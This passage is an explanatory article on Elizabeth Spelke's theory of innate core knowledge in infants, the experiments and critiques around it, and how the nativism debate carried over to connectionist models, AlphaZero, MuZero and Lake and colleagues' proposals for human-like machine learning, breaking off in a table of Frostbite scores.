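# Elizabeth Spelke and the debate over innate structure in minds and machines

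## Spelke's case for innate core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard University, has spent more than forty years studying what human infants know about the world. Her work bears on an old question in philosophy and psychology about what a learner must already have before it can learn anything. Spelke argues that babies start with a small number of innate systems, which she calls core knowledge, for representing objects, places, number, geometric form, agents and social beings. Her answer interests artificial intelligence researchers because they face a similar question when they decide how much to build into a machine and how much to leave to training.

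Nativists hold that much of the structure guiding learning is present before the relevant experience, while empiricists hold that general learning mechanisms produce most knowledge from experience. Both sides accept that learners start with some psychological structure. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, the philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2024) argue that the two sides disagree about what belongs in the acquisition base, their term for all the unlearned psychological structures from which learning proceeds. Empiricists largely limit this base to sensory and motor representations, plus learning mechanisms that work the same way on any subject matter. Nativists add abstract representations and mechanisms that specialise in particular subjects.

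The thinking behind large-scale deep learning is a modern counterpart of empiricism. Engineers take a network of many layers of simple numerical units and adjust the connections between them until the network makes few errors on a large body of data. Such a network still has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. For example, a network that applies the same small filter at every position in a picture will tend to treat a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right. Its designers have built in learning machinery but no knowledge of cats. Innate learning machinery (architecture, objectives, procedures) differs from innate content, such as the concept of a bounded object that goes on existing when out of sight. Spelke argues that human infants have innate content. The claim that an intelligent machine needs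 it too is separate, and mostly other people have argued for it from her work.

### The six systems

The main statement of the theory is *What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2022), a book on the first year of life. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) condenses the evidence. Each core knowledge system covers one kind of thing, and most have well-documented gaps.

| System | What it represents | A limit in early life |
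|---|---|---|
| Objects | Solid bodies that hold together and move along continuous paths | At 10 months, infants do not use shape or kind to keep track of hidden things |
| Places | Distances and directions of the surfaces around a moving animal | Disoriented toddlers ignore a brightly coloured wall |
| Number | The approximate size of a set | Newborns tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
| Form | Shapes and functions of living things that grow, especially plants | Few studies so far |
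| Agents | Beings that move themselves and act efficiently towards goals | Newborns attend equally to the movements of a person and a hen |
| Social beings | Individuals who share experiences and form lasting bonds | Newborns attend equally to the direct gaze of a person, a monkey and a sheep |

Spelke attributes the same unusual combination of properties to all six. They represent abstract features, such as the solidity of an untouched object, that no sense organ registers directly. They work automatically whenever a person attends to something of the right kind, and people have no conscious access to them. Other animals have them too. They keep the same limits from infancy to adulthood, whatever the adult has come to believe. She therefore places core knowledge between perception and belief.

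Research on navigation illustrates what she means. Cheng and Gallistel found in the 1980s that rats that had seen food in a rectangular room and then lost their bearings searched for it by the distances and directions of the walls, ignoring obvious landmarks such as a single white wall. Linda Hermer and Spelke tried a version of the task on 18-month-old toddlers to learn why humans navigate so much more flexibly than rats, but the toddlers behaved like the rats. They used the landmarks only when they had kept their bearings. Adults use both kinds of cue, and will mention a landmark such as a blue wall if someone asks how they chose. In a room without landmarks, many adults said they had guessed among the four corners, but they had searched only the corners that fitted the room's geometry.

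Spelke thinks these properties occur together. A system that began in a remote ancestor and survives in very different descendants probably represents something useful to all of them, so it is more likely to represent a concept like *plant* than one like *coconut*. She made the wording of this argument more precise after the philosopher Armin Schulz (2024), in *Core knowledge and its role in explaining uniquely human cognition*, pointed out that evolution cannot select a trait for the benefit of descendants who do not yet exist.

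### Objects behind screens

Spelke came to the theory by studying how infants perceive objects. In 1983 she and her student Philip Kellman reported a study of whether infants see a partly hidden object as whole. They relied on the fact that infants look less and less at a repeated display, which is called habituation, and look longer again when something seems different to them. Four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once their looking declined, the experimenters removed the block and showed, on alternating trials, either one complete rod or two short rods separated by a gap. Both displays matched the parts of the rod the infants had seen, so longer looking at one would suggest that it differed from what they had taken to be behind the block.

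When the rod had stood still, the infants' looking time rose equally for both displays. They apparently had not perceived the hidden part as either connected or broken, although an adult immediately sees a single rod. When the visible ends had moved back and forth together, infants looked longer at the two pieces, so they had perceived one connected rod. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) then moved the infants in a chair. Infants perceived a connected rod when the rod moved, even if the chair moved in step with it and the rod's image stayed at the same spot in their field of view. They did not do so when the rod stood still and only its image shifted. Perceiving a whole object therefore depended on the object's movement through space, and Spelke concluded that neither the Gestalt theories of perception nor the research on visible surfaces could account for this.

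Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985) then tested whether infants expect a fully hidden object to persist and take up space. Five-month-old infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped when it reached it. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full half circle, as though the box were gone. Infants looked longer at the impossible event. This method, called violation of expectation, compares infants' responses to a possible and an impossible event. Infants who cared only about new movements should have looked longer at the possible event, because the shortened swing was new to them. But infants who had not quite tired of the full swing might have looked longer at it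 because it was familiar.

Infants' failures matter as much to Spelke as their successes. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed 10-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out in turn from opposite sides of one screen, never both at once. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed the difference between duck and shoe, since they looked longer at the alternating pair than at two identical shoes, but they did not use it to count objects. In a related study with two screens and a visible gap between them, infants did look longer when only one object turned up, because a single object could not have crossed the gap unseen. This pattern fits a specialised system for tracking bodies through space and time better than it fits a general ability to reason from whatever one has noticed.

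Spelke also notes a weakness in this literature. Experiments on continuous motion sometimes fail to replicate when infants watch video instead of real objects. She attributes these failures to the edited footage and video calls that children now grow up with, in which things appear and vanish all the time.

She favours a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the system may work like the physics engine of a video game. A physics engine takes the positions and motions of solid bodies at one moment and computes approximate positions and motions for the next. An infant with a similar system could run it forward to predict where a hidden object will be.

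### From looking times to innateness

Looking times may show what a four-month-old expects, but they cannot show where the expectation came from, because the infant has already spent four months watching objects pass behind one another. Spelke therefore relies on tests of newborns and on controlled rearing, in which experimenters raise an animal without a given kind of experience and then test it on first exposure.

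The model for this work is the visual cliff of Eleanor Gibson, who supervised Spelke's doctorate. Gibson put animals on a platform between a surface one small step down and a surface far below, and covered both with glass so that the deep side was safe. Rats reared in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Cats reared in the dark walked on both sides at first, then began to avoid the deep side as their vision improved, though they had always found it safe.

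The key animal evidence about objects comes from the domestic chick, which sees and walks soon after hatching and imprints on, or becomes attached to, a conspicuous thing it meets early in life. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara (1995) raised newly hatched chicks with a red cardboard triangle, which the chicks came to treat as a companion. Within days, the researchers gave the chicks a choice between a triangle partly covered by a bar and a set of separate triangle fragments. The chicks went to the partly covered triangle. A chick that registered only visible patches of red would have had little reason to prefer it, because the bar also left only patches in view. Another group repeated the finding in 1996 with a procedure closer to the one psychologists use with babies.

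The result created a puzzle, as Vallortigara (2024) recounts in *Core knowledge as a neuro-ethologist views it*, because human infants seemed to need about four months to do what chicks did at the start of life. Valenza and colleagues (2006) found a possible answer by showing newborn infants a rod in stroboscopic motion, which jumped rapidly from place to place instead of gliding as in earlier displays. The newborns perceived this rod as whole. Vallortigara concludes that the mechanism is there at birth and that immature motion perception usually masks it. Spelke adds that success with this kind of motion is a signature of the superior colliculus, an old structure beneath the cortex. The chick and newborn results support each other, but both are limited, because chicks are not human and the newborns succeeded only with one unusual display.

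Much then depends on what "innate" means. In the book, Spelke called a system innate if it was present and functional at the infant's first effective perceptual encounters with the things it applies to. Schulz objected that this definition would count a child's knowledge that big snakes are dangerous as innate if the child heard it before ever seeing one. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, accepted the point and changed "perceptual" to "informational". On the revised definition, a learned system is one that such informational encounters have shaped. Calling a capacity innate therefore rules out only learning about a kind of thing from information about that kind of thing. The capacity may still appear after birth, and its development may involve activity in the brain.

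### Objections from both sides

Twenty-five commentaries accompanied the précis. The most basic objection came from two developmental psychologists, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* They argue that every trait emerges from the interaction of genes with conditions inside and outside the body, and that labelling an ability "core" means no longer asking how it came about. They also dispute the inference from controlled rearing. In their view, depriving an animal of an experience can show only that the experience is probably not directly involved in a behaviour. They add that similar organs in different species can differ in important ways, so results from fish or chicks do not apply to human babies without further evidence.

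Spelke replies that their idea of learning, as any functional change resulting from experience, is too broad to be useful because it would include the effects of a concussion from a fall. She also rejects their demand that researchers treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until someone has ruled it out. No experiment could meet this demand, because a living animal always receives some stimulation, if only from its own heartbeat. A good experiment tests one hypothesis against reasonable rivals.

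That is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves the mechanism unexplained. The closest Spelke comes to an explanation is an analogy with vision. In fetal mice, waves of spontaneous activity in the retina imitate the flow of images that the animal will later see as it moves about. Spelke suggests that similar activity before birth might simulate solid bodies moving and colliding, and so prepare the infant for real ones. She offers this as a guess, and nobody has yet observed such activity for objects.

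Vincent Reid (2024), in *The key to understanding core knowledge resides in the fetus*, approves of much of the theory but thinks its account of development starts too late. In the last three months of pregnancy, fetuses move their eyes to follow a light on the mother's abdomen, and they hear enough speech for it to shape the melody of their cries after birth. Newborns have therefore already begun to learn. Spelke answers that dark-reared rats and controlled-reared chicks, most of which also had no light before birth or hatching, perceive the world at least as well as newborn humans do, so visual learning in the womb can have only a limited role. Her reply does not address all of Reid's objection, because he also mentions sound, touch and the fetus's own movements, which darkness does not exclude.

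Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler, who were also doctoral students of Gibson's, have a different worry, about the measurements. In *What we don't know about what babies know* (2024), they think Spelke draws rich conclusions from a simple behaviour. A standard looking-time study reduces everything a baby does to seconds of looking, averaged over a group. Researchers accept a preference for either the new or the familiar display as evidence that infants can tell the two apart, so the meaning of a long look is uncertain. Infants often show no facial expression of surprise during the long looks that researchers describe as surprise. Adolph and Schmuckler also note that Gibson came to believe, late in life, that animals learn to avoid a drop, even if they can see depth from the start.

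Their best evidence bears directly on the rod study. Johnson, Slemmer and Amso (2004) tracked the eyes of 3-month-old infants and found that those who looked at the visible parts of the moving rod later responded to the two-piece display as new, while those who looked mainly at the block or the background did not. Perceiving a whole rod evidently depends on where a baby looks. A nativist can say that an infant must look at the ends of a rod before any system can connect them, while an empiricist can say that babies first have to learn where to look. Spelke does not address this finding in her reply. She defends looking as a form of exploration, guided by what infants know, and points out that studies of reaching support all her conclusions about objects, as do many studies of animals that walk or swim to their goals. She also denies that her interpretation is rich, because infants who fail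 to tell a duck from a shoe when they track hidden things have knowledge that is abstract and rather thin.

Margolis and Laurence make the opposite criticism. They accept innate representations in all six areas but think there must be many more, possibly including a universal grammar, biases of attention and some representation of what is merely possible. They ask how a learner with no sense of possibility could acquire the idea of what might have been. Spelke partly agrees. When a rat meets an unexpected barrier, cells in its hippocampus that normally mark its location fire in sequences corresponding to several alternative routes before it sets off. She takes this to mean that representations of possibility may well be innate, and that they build on the core system for places.

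They also disagree about whether more innate concepts would help. Spelke writes of "the curse of a compositional mind", by which she means that a creature able to combine many concepts freely has a vast number of combinations to search. Margolis and Laurence reply that adults have far more concepts than infants and manage perfectly well.

### Why language comes in

Core knowledge cannot by itself explain why children learn so much, because rats, chicks and fish have it too. The abstract for MIT's *Colloquium on the Brain and Cognition with Elizabeth Spelke* puts this problem at the centre of her later work. Spelke argues that humans have a second source of learning in their native language. The core systems compete for attention, so a young infant can treat a person as an agent acting on an object or as a social partner, but not both at once. Words provide a common medium for combining representations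 from different systems. Because people mostly talk about what is useful and relevant, their speech also guides children through the huge space of possible concepts.

In a variant of the duck-and-shoe experiment, Xu found that infants of about 9 months do infer two objects behind the screen if a speaker announces them with different nouns ("Look, a truck. Look, a duck"), but not if the speaker says "a toy" both times. Spelke proposes that from about 10 months, infants begin to see people as social agents, who act on objects for social reasons such as giving. At about 12 months they begin to grasp that people can have different experiences of the same thing, helped by discovering that *animal*, *dog* and *Fido* can all apply to one pet.

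She sets this hypothesis against three others, which trace human learning to an innate urge to share experiences, an innate readiness to teach and be taught, or an innate talent for symbols. Tauzin, Jacob and Gergely (2024), in *Early pragmatic expectations in human infancy*, cite a result that complicates her hypothesis. In a 2010 experiment, an adult voice greeted 10-month-old infants and a hand then showed what each of two new objects could do, without naming either. Those infants, too, expected two objects behind the screen, but not when a mechanical sound replaced the greeting. Being addressed seems to be able to produce some of the effect that Spelke attributes to nouns. She leans toward her own hypothesis but describes the causal role of language as an open question.

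### Recent challenges, and her remarks on machines

In a March 2026 talk hosted by the cognitive science centre at Rutgers University, Spelke responded to three challenges: that the core systems are perceptual and not conceptual, that they interact too heavily to be modular, and that they do not help children with the symbolic skills schools teach (RuCCS, 2026).

Brian Scholl (2024) had already argued strongly for the first in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, which finds that adult vision follows many of the same rules about objects that infants follow. Perhaps babies simply see the world that way. Spelke answered in 2024 that navigation and social reasoning depend on lasting representations of things nobody can see, such as a distant destination or the bond between two people.

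The second concerns her claim that each system follows its own rules regardless of what a person believes. Liu and Xu argued in their commentary that preschool children and adults can revise core principles. Spelke replied that explicit beliefs change while the underlying core system keeps working as before. Her reply is hard to test because any sign of flexibility can be attributed to explicit beliefs.

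Her own field trials produced mixed evidence on the third challenge. Preschool games that exercised only the sense of approximate number produced no lasting gains in school mathematics. Games that linked sets and shapes to number words and symbols had stronger and longer-lasting effects than games that used words and symbols alone.

Spelke has said fairly little about machines. In the book she writes that artificial intelligence has sped up some of the slow, general learning processes found in people and animals. The largest machines now beat people at board games such as Go and chess, but only after processing more data than a person could take in over a lifetime. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, and they reach a commonsense understanding of their surroundings from far less information. Berke and Jara-Ettinger, in *Core knowledge, visual illusions, and the discovery of the self*,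 take her to mean that core knowledge and language together account for the difference. The comparison is about how much data each kind of learner needs, and better learning machinery could in principle narrow the gap as well as innate content could. The suggestion that AI systems would benefit from built-in priors comes from Vallortigara, who reads the book as hinting at it.

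## The exchanges with connectionists and deep-learning researchers

Spelke's evidence that babies represent hidden objects raised the question of why they don't search for them sooner. Infants of three and a half months look longer when a hidden object seems to have vanished, but they do not search for hidden objects until about eight months. The usual explanation in the 1990s was that young infants know where a toy is but cannot yet perform one action in order to perform another, such as lifting a cloth to reach the toy. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, thought instead that the knowledge itself was still weak because infants were still acquiring it.

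Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, first tested the usual explanation. They taught 7-month-olds to press a button that made a distant toy slide within reach, then lowered either a transparent or an opaque screen in front of it. On half the trials there was no toy. With the transparent screen, infants pressed the button on 4.7 of seven trials when the toy was there and on 2.9 when it was not. With the opaque screen, the figures were 3.6 and 3.5. The button was equally easy to press in both conditions, so a lack of skill could not explain why the toy's presence stopped affecting how often infants pressed once it was out of sight. Only twelve infants completed this experiment, but two similar ones had the same result.

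### A network that learns to expect a hidden ball

The researchers then built a small network to show how such knowledge could grow. Its world contains a ball, which sits still, and a barrier, which slides in front of the ball, waits there and slides back. At each time step, the input units register which of these things is visible and where. They pass activity to 15 internal units, which also receive their own state from the previous step. From the internal units, the network predicts the next input. If x(t) is the input at time t, h(t) the state of the internal units and p(t + 1) the prediction, then:

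h(t) = f(W x(t) + R h(t − 1))

p(t + 1) = g(V h(t))

W, R and V are the connection strengths, which start at random values, and f and g convert each unit's total input into a level of activity. The network learns through small changes to W, R and V that reduce the difference between the prediction p(t + 1) and the actual next input x(t + 1). Nobody has to label the data, because the next input is the right answer. Engineers now call this self-supervised learning.

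While the barrier covers the ball, the input is the same as on trials with no ball. The only trace of the ball is whatever activity survives in the internal units. Early in training, this activity dies away, so the network wrongly predicts an empty space when the barrier moves off. The network can reduce this error only by keeping the two kinds of trial distinct while the ball is hidden, so learning gradually strengthens the connections that sustain the ball's pattern of activity.

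The resulting memory varied in strength. After 100 rounds of training, the pattern for a hidden ball was faint. After 1,000 rounds, it closely resembled the pattern for a visible ball, but at every stage it faded the longer the ball stayed hidden.

Munakata and colleagues treated their network's failed predictions as the counterpart of an infant's long look. To model reaching, they added a second set of output units that used the same internal units but began learning later and at a tenth of the speed. Midway through training, the prediction units responded differently depending on whether a ball was hidden or absent, while the reaching units responded differently only if the ball was in view. A faint memory of the ball was enough for prediction but not for reaching. When the researchers froze the reaching connections and let only the memory improve, the reaching response to hidden balls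 still developed almost normally.

The model shows that one slowly strengthening memory could produce the pattern seen in infants, but not that it does. Munakata and colleagues manually imposed the delay in reaching, and the reaching units predicted positions, just as the other output did, rather than controlling an arm. The researchers also say that the data gave them no reason to prefer their account to one with separate memories for looking and reaching.

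The network's designers also built in learning machinery that counts as innate, namely the feedback among the internal units, the goal of prediction and the learning rule. They gave it a world already divided into a ball and a barrier, a simplification they did not attribute to infants. Spelke had argued in 1994, in a passage that Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996) quote in *Rethinking Innateness*, that children could not learn the basic principles about objects if they needed those same principles to divide experience into objects. The network does not answer that argument, because its input was already divided into objects. It does answer a narrower one, because it learned to predict that hidden objects persist without having that principle built in.

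It is less clear how well the networks generalize. A version trained on 30 objects also predicted that five new objects sharing features with them would reappear. But the networks failed when the barrier came from the other side or the ball was in a new position, as simulations by the psychologist Gary Marcus had suggested. Munakata and colleagues replied that infants see far more variety than their networks were trained on, and that only networks trained on comparable experience could settle the question.

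They were also less opposed to Spelke than this may suggest. They mainly objected to treating object permanence as a principle that infants consult. Planets follow Kepler's laws without consulting them, and infants might likewise behave in accordance with a principle without representing it as such. The researchers allowed that the tendency to behave that way might even be present at birth.

### What could be innate

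*Rethinking Innateness*, whose authors included one of the network's designers, gave this position a general form. It separates three things that could be innate:

- **Representations** are specific patterns of connection between neurons in the cortex, detailed enough to carry knowledge of physics or grammar.
- **Architecture** covers the types of neuron in a region, its layers and typical wiring, and its links to other regions.
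- **Timing** determines when each part develops relative to the others.

Elman and colleagues accept innate architecture and timing, and insist they are not empiricists. They reject innate representations for higher-level knowledge because they read two decades of research on vertebrate brains as showing that genes are very unlikely to specify individual connections in the cortex. As an example of the view they oppose, they quote a 1994 statement by Susan Carey and Spelke that innate systems of knowledge guide human reasoning.

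Their argument depends on defining knowledge as a fine pattern of connections and then asking whether genes lay that pattern down. But the brain's own activity could also form such a pattern before birth, without genes specifying it or outside objects shaping it. The argument is also about the cortex, whereas Spelke has since pointed to the superior colliculus, beneath the cortex, as a likely basis for newborns' perception of objects.

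Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, replies to this and other criticisms. She writes that nativists and empiricists disagree about whether knowledge of things in the world develops through encounters with those things, not about whether genes need an environment, which everyone accepts. She also objects to calling any change in infants' behaviour "learning". An ability that seems new may have been there all along, hidden by poor eyesight or clumsy hands, or it may have matured. To show learning, researchers must show that different experience leads to different knowledge.

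Some critics argued that it was simpler to assume infants know nothing until the evidence forces a different conclusion. Spelke answered that simplicity should be judged across a whole theory of development, and that one assuming a simpler infant usually needs a more complicated account of how the infant becomes an adult. When critics complained that calling knowledge innate explains nothing, she replied that every theory has to describe some starting state, even if it consists of only senses and a learning mechanism. The connectionists did, however, have a mechanism for the changes they described.

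Spelke was more cautious in 1998 than she was later. She thought the evidence for innate knowledge was strongest for depth and faces, and left open whether human infants' perception of partly hidden objects is innate. She also accepted that a lack of skill could not fully explain why infants fail to search for hidden objects. In a further experiment by Munakata, 6-month-olds reached more often for a moving object that a blackout had made invisible than for one that had gone behind a screen. When the lights went out just as the object passed behind the screen, they reached as often as in the blackout alone. Munakata concluded that the sight of the screen competes with a weaker memory of what is behind it. Spelke adopted this idea and proposed that people represent hidden objects at every age but get better at directing attention to them. Memory for hidden objects can grow stronger with age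 whether or not it was learned, so the looking and reaching data are consistent with both views.

### The panel at MIT

Spelke faced a later version of this argument in 2011, on a nature and nurture panel at an MIT symposium (transcribed in InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds, and Machines*). She presented the core systems as innate and cited a navigation experiment in which Vallortigara raised some chicks in enclosures with corners and others in a cylinder, which offers no useful geometry. Both groups used the shape of a rectangular room equally well the first time they were in one.

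Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, argued for reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. In his laboratory's model of a young songbird, one brain pathway makes small random changes to the song, and the model keeps a change only if it brings the song closer to a stored template. A few thousand attempts turn a scratchy noise into a good imitation of a zebra finch's song. His other main example was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which reached the level of the best human players after playing itself hundreds of thousands of times. Sejnowski suggested that a similarly simple reward system, attached to a powerful cortex, might drive human choices.

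These examples show how much skill can develop from feedback that indicates only "better" or "worse". They are weaker evidence about where knowledge of objects comes from, because the songbird model starts with its template already in place and the backgammon program received the board position as input. Sejnowski also described finches raised without a tutor. Their song was abnormal, but over several generations their descendants returned to the normal song. He took this as evidence of innate knowledge that needs time and experience to emerge.

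In the discussion of how infants could have such abstract knowledge so early, Sejnowski credited evolution, which he called "a form of very slow learning". The causal and spatial structure of the world does not change, so it makes sense for a brain to have knowledge of it from the start. This concedes most of Spelke's position, since the individual infant would still have the knowledge before learning it. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects to calling evolution learning. If any change over time counts as learning, he writes, so does the formation of rocks. Evolution is a way of producing built-in knowledge, not an alternative to it.

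Mriganka Sur, a neuroscientist at MIT, disagreed with Spelke more sharply. His laboratory had redirected signals from the eyes of young animals to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the cells formed a crude map of those angles. So incoming activity had helped determine how the cortex developed. Sur accused Spelke of believing that development is merely permissive, meaning that the environment nourishes a growing brain, as it does a growing limb, but doesn't instruct it. He said that a chick that avoids a drop depends on vision and balance, and that those systems need instruction from outside and from the brain's own activity.

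Spelke said she would not deny anything he had said about the chick, but she distinguished two questions that the panel had been treating as one. The first is how genes interact with their products and surroundings as a brain forms, a process in which the two influences are inseparable. Her definition of "innate" concerns only the second question, which is what a whole but inexperienced animal can do when it first meets the outside world.

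Tenenbaum then suggested how Sur and Spelke could both be right, based on the waves of spontaneous retinal activity that Spelke later cited in her guess about development before birth. Like simple objects, the waves move smoothly and do not suddenly appear or vanish. Ordinary mechanisms of plasticity could use them to form a concept of an object before the eyes have seen one, as if evolution had supplied a small simulation of the world to practise on. Such a concept would be learned in Sur's sense and innate in Spelke's. The brain might plausibly learn from retinal waves that things hold together and move continuously. It is harder to see how it could learn from them that an object persists when hidden behind another, since the waves are never hidden in this way.

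The distinction removes much of the quarrel, including the complaint that nativists ignore how genes and environment interact, but it leaves a disagreement about facts. Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and three colleagues, who had all co-written *Rethinking Innateness*, had already described this disagreement well in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?* (1998). They wrote that theories differ over how rich and how specialised the innate part is, and how directly genes or environment produce the result.

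### AlphaZero and the blank slate

The argument turned to machines in October 2017, when Marcus debated Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at New York University and Facebook. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, compared their disagreement to the one between nativists and empiricists. LeCun expected advanced AI to rely mostly on general learning mechanisms. Marcus thought such systems would remain limited without much more built-in machinery for particular subjects.

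Marcus proposed ten things to build in, drawing partly on Spelke's work. They included representations of objects, causality, places and paths, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. By Marcus's account, LeCun said that none of the ten needed to be innate. Yet one of them was translational invariance, the ability to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. LeCun was famous for building this into networks through convolution, the repeated use of one small filter, and had written in 1989 that networks generalise better with more built-in knowledge.

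However, enough training data can make up for having less of this built-in structure. Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed in 2020 that image-recognition networks with much less of it did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on up to 300 million.

Marcus's 2018 article applies the same question to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs from the company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing themselves. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus writes cognition as a function of four things:

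cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, the layout of the board, convolution and Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores branching sequences of moves and keeps statistics on how they turn out. It also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. DeepMind left this out for chess, where it isn't true.

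Marcus is right that the program did not start as a blank slate, but little of what he lists resembles core knowledge. Search and convolution are learning machinery, or close to it, and the rules of Go are more specific than any innate knowledge anyone attributes to infants. He concedes that his positive case is weaker, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many problems. Spelke contributed a smaller point, which Tenenbaum and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also made to Marcus, that the program might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of another size, whereas a person would not.

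DeepMind soon removed one item on his list. Its MuZero system, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, planned ahead without the rules of its games. It learned to turn a position into an internal state, predict how a move would change that state, and estimate how good the result was. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. Marcus had expected a system for both board games and Atari to need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero had less built-in knowledge (Marcus's k), though it still received a list of legal moves for the current position. It kept tree search and convolution, so its built-in algorithms (his a) had hardly changed.

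Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their systems, only to be overtaken by methods that exploited growing computing power. He concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, and stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, a list that overlaps considerably with Spelke's.

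The essay has held up well as advice to engineers, but it has little bearing on infants. Its evidence concerns which methods win as computing becomes cheaper, and a baby cannot wait for a larger brain or collect a million times more experience. The essay also doesn't show that built-in concepts are useless when data are scarce. Engineers who want to follow Spelke instead would have to choose what to build in, because her account leaves some of the details open. In an email that Marcus quotes, she listed six core systems but said it was not yet clear whether the one for objects represents forces and masses or only bodies and motions.

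None of the three has since changed sides. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticised large language models for relying on human text and predicted that systems learning from their own experience would overtake them, in another instance of the bitter lesson. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a machine with fixed drives, comparable to pain and hunger, and separate modules for perception and planning, but he still expected it to learn about objects mainly by observation. In *The New York Times* in September 2025, Marcus again cited Spelke and called for machines with built-in basic concepts of time, space and causality.

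## The debate over "Building machines that learn and think like people"

Marcus's list named ten things to build in but didn't explain how a machine would use them. There was already a fuller plan in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman released as a preprint in 2016. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2017 with 27 commentaries and a reply. The paper contrasts two kinds of learning. A pattern recogniser finds features that predict a label or a reward. A model builder forms a model of what causes the things it observes, and can then use it to explain, imagine and plan. The four scientists thought that people mainly build models, and that the deep learning systems of the time mainly recognised patterns.

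### The ingredients

Lake and colleagues begin with what they call start-up software, an early understanding of physics and psychology. They mention other core systems but concentrate on objects and agents. Infants' expectations about both speed up later learning. For example, someone who watches an expert video game player avoid birds can infer that the birds are dangerous without ever seeing a collision.

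Learning then extends these early models. A causal model represents, at some level of abstraction, the process that produced the data. Compositionality lets a learner build new concepts from familiar parts, so a person who knows wheels, platforms and handlebars can understand an unfamiliar scooter. Learning to learn means that experience with earlier tasks makes related ones easier. Because rich models are slow to use, the plan also needs fast inference. A neural network can learn to predict the conclusions of slower reasoning, and a planner can use its model to generate practice data for a quicker, more habitual system.

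The article's authors call themselves "agnostic with regards to the origins of the key ingredients". They claim that the ingredients are in place long before a child first plays a video game, and that they matter for learning it, whether they come from evolution, experience or both. Their argument therefore does not assume Spelke's thesis about infants. They were less neutral about engineering. They doubted that training a fixed network from scratch could produce such representations, however much data it had, and suggested building in infant-like knowledge, or strong biases towards it, as an alternative.

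### Learning a character from one example

"Building machines that learn and think like people" used handwriting as its first test case. Neural networks could read digits with an error rate of 0.2%, but only after training on 6,000 examples of each digit. A person who sees one unfamiliar letter can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, draw new versions of it, divide it into strokes and invent other letters in the same style.

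Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had built a system in 2015, called Bayesian Program Learning, that could do much of this. It treats a character as a short program for moving a pen. The program picks small movements from a library, joins them into strokes and specifies how the strokes connect. Given an image, the system searches for programs that could have produced it and ranks them by Bayes' rule:

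P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

The first term on the right measures how well the program accounts for the image. The second is higher for programs whose strokes and connections are typical of characters in general. Running the best program again, with some variation, produces new examples of the character.

After studying about 150 characters from five alphabets, the system matched people at recognising a new character from a single example. People made errors on about 4% of trials. The best convolutional network made errors on 23% of trials after training on five alphabets. After training on 30 alphabets, it still made two to three times as many errors as people.

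The result is good evidence for causal, compositional models but weaker evidence for start-up software, because the designers gave the system the idea of pen strokes, which no infant has. Lake and colleagues concede that people might learn some of the structure built into the system, and that a human-like machine should eventually learn it too.

### Learning to play Frostbite

The second test case was Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player jumps between moving ice floes, and landing on a white floe turns it blue and adds a piece to an igloo. The player must avoid birds and bears and enter the finished igloo before time runs out.

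DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, had learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and mostly picks the action with the highest value. It reached human level on 29 of the games, but Frostbite was one of its worst. The table compares scores with a professional player's average after about two hours of practice. Pressing buttons at random earns about 1.5% of that average.

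| Player | Practice on Frostbite | Score relative to the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Professional player | About 2 hours | 100% (4,335 points) |
| Ullman | About 15 minutes | 180% (7,810 points) |
| Tenenbaum | At most 20 minutes | 155% (6,710 points) |
| DQN | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |

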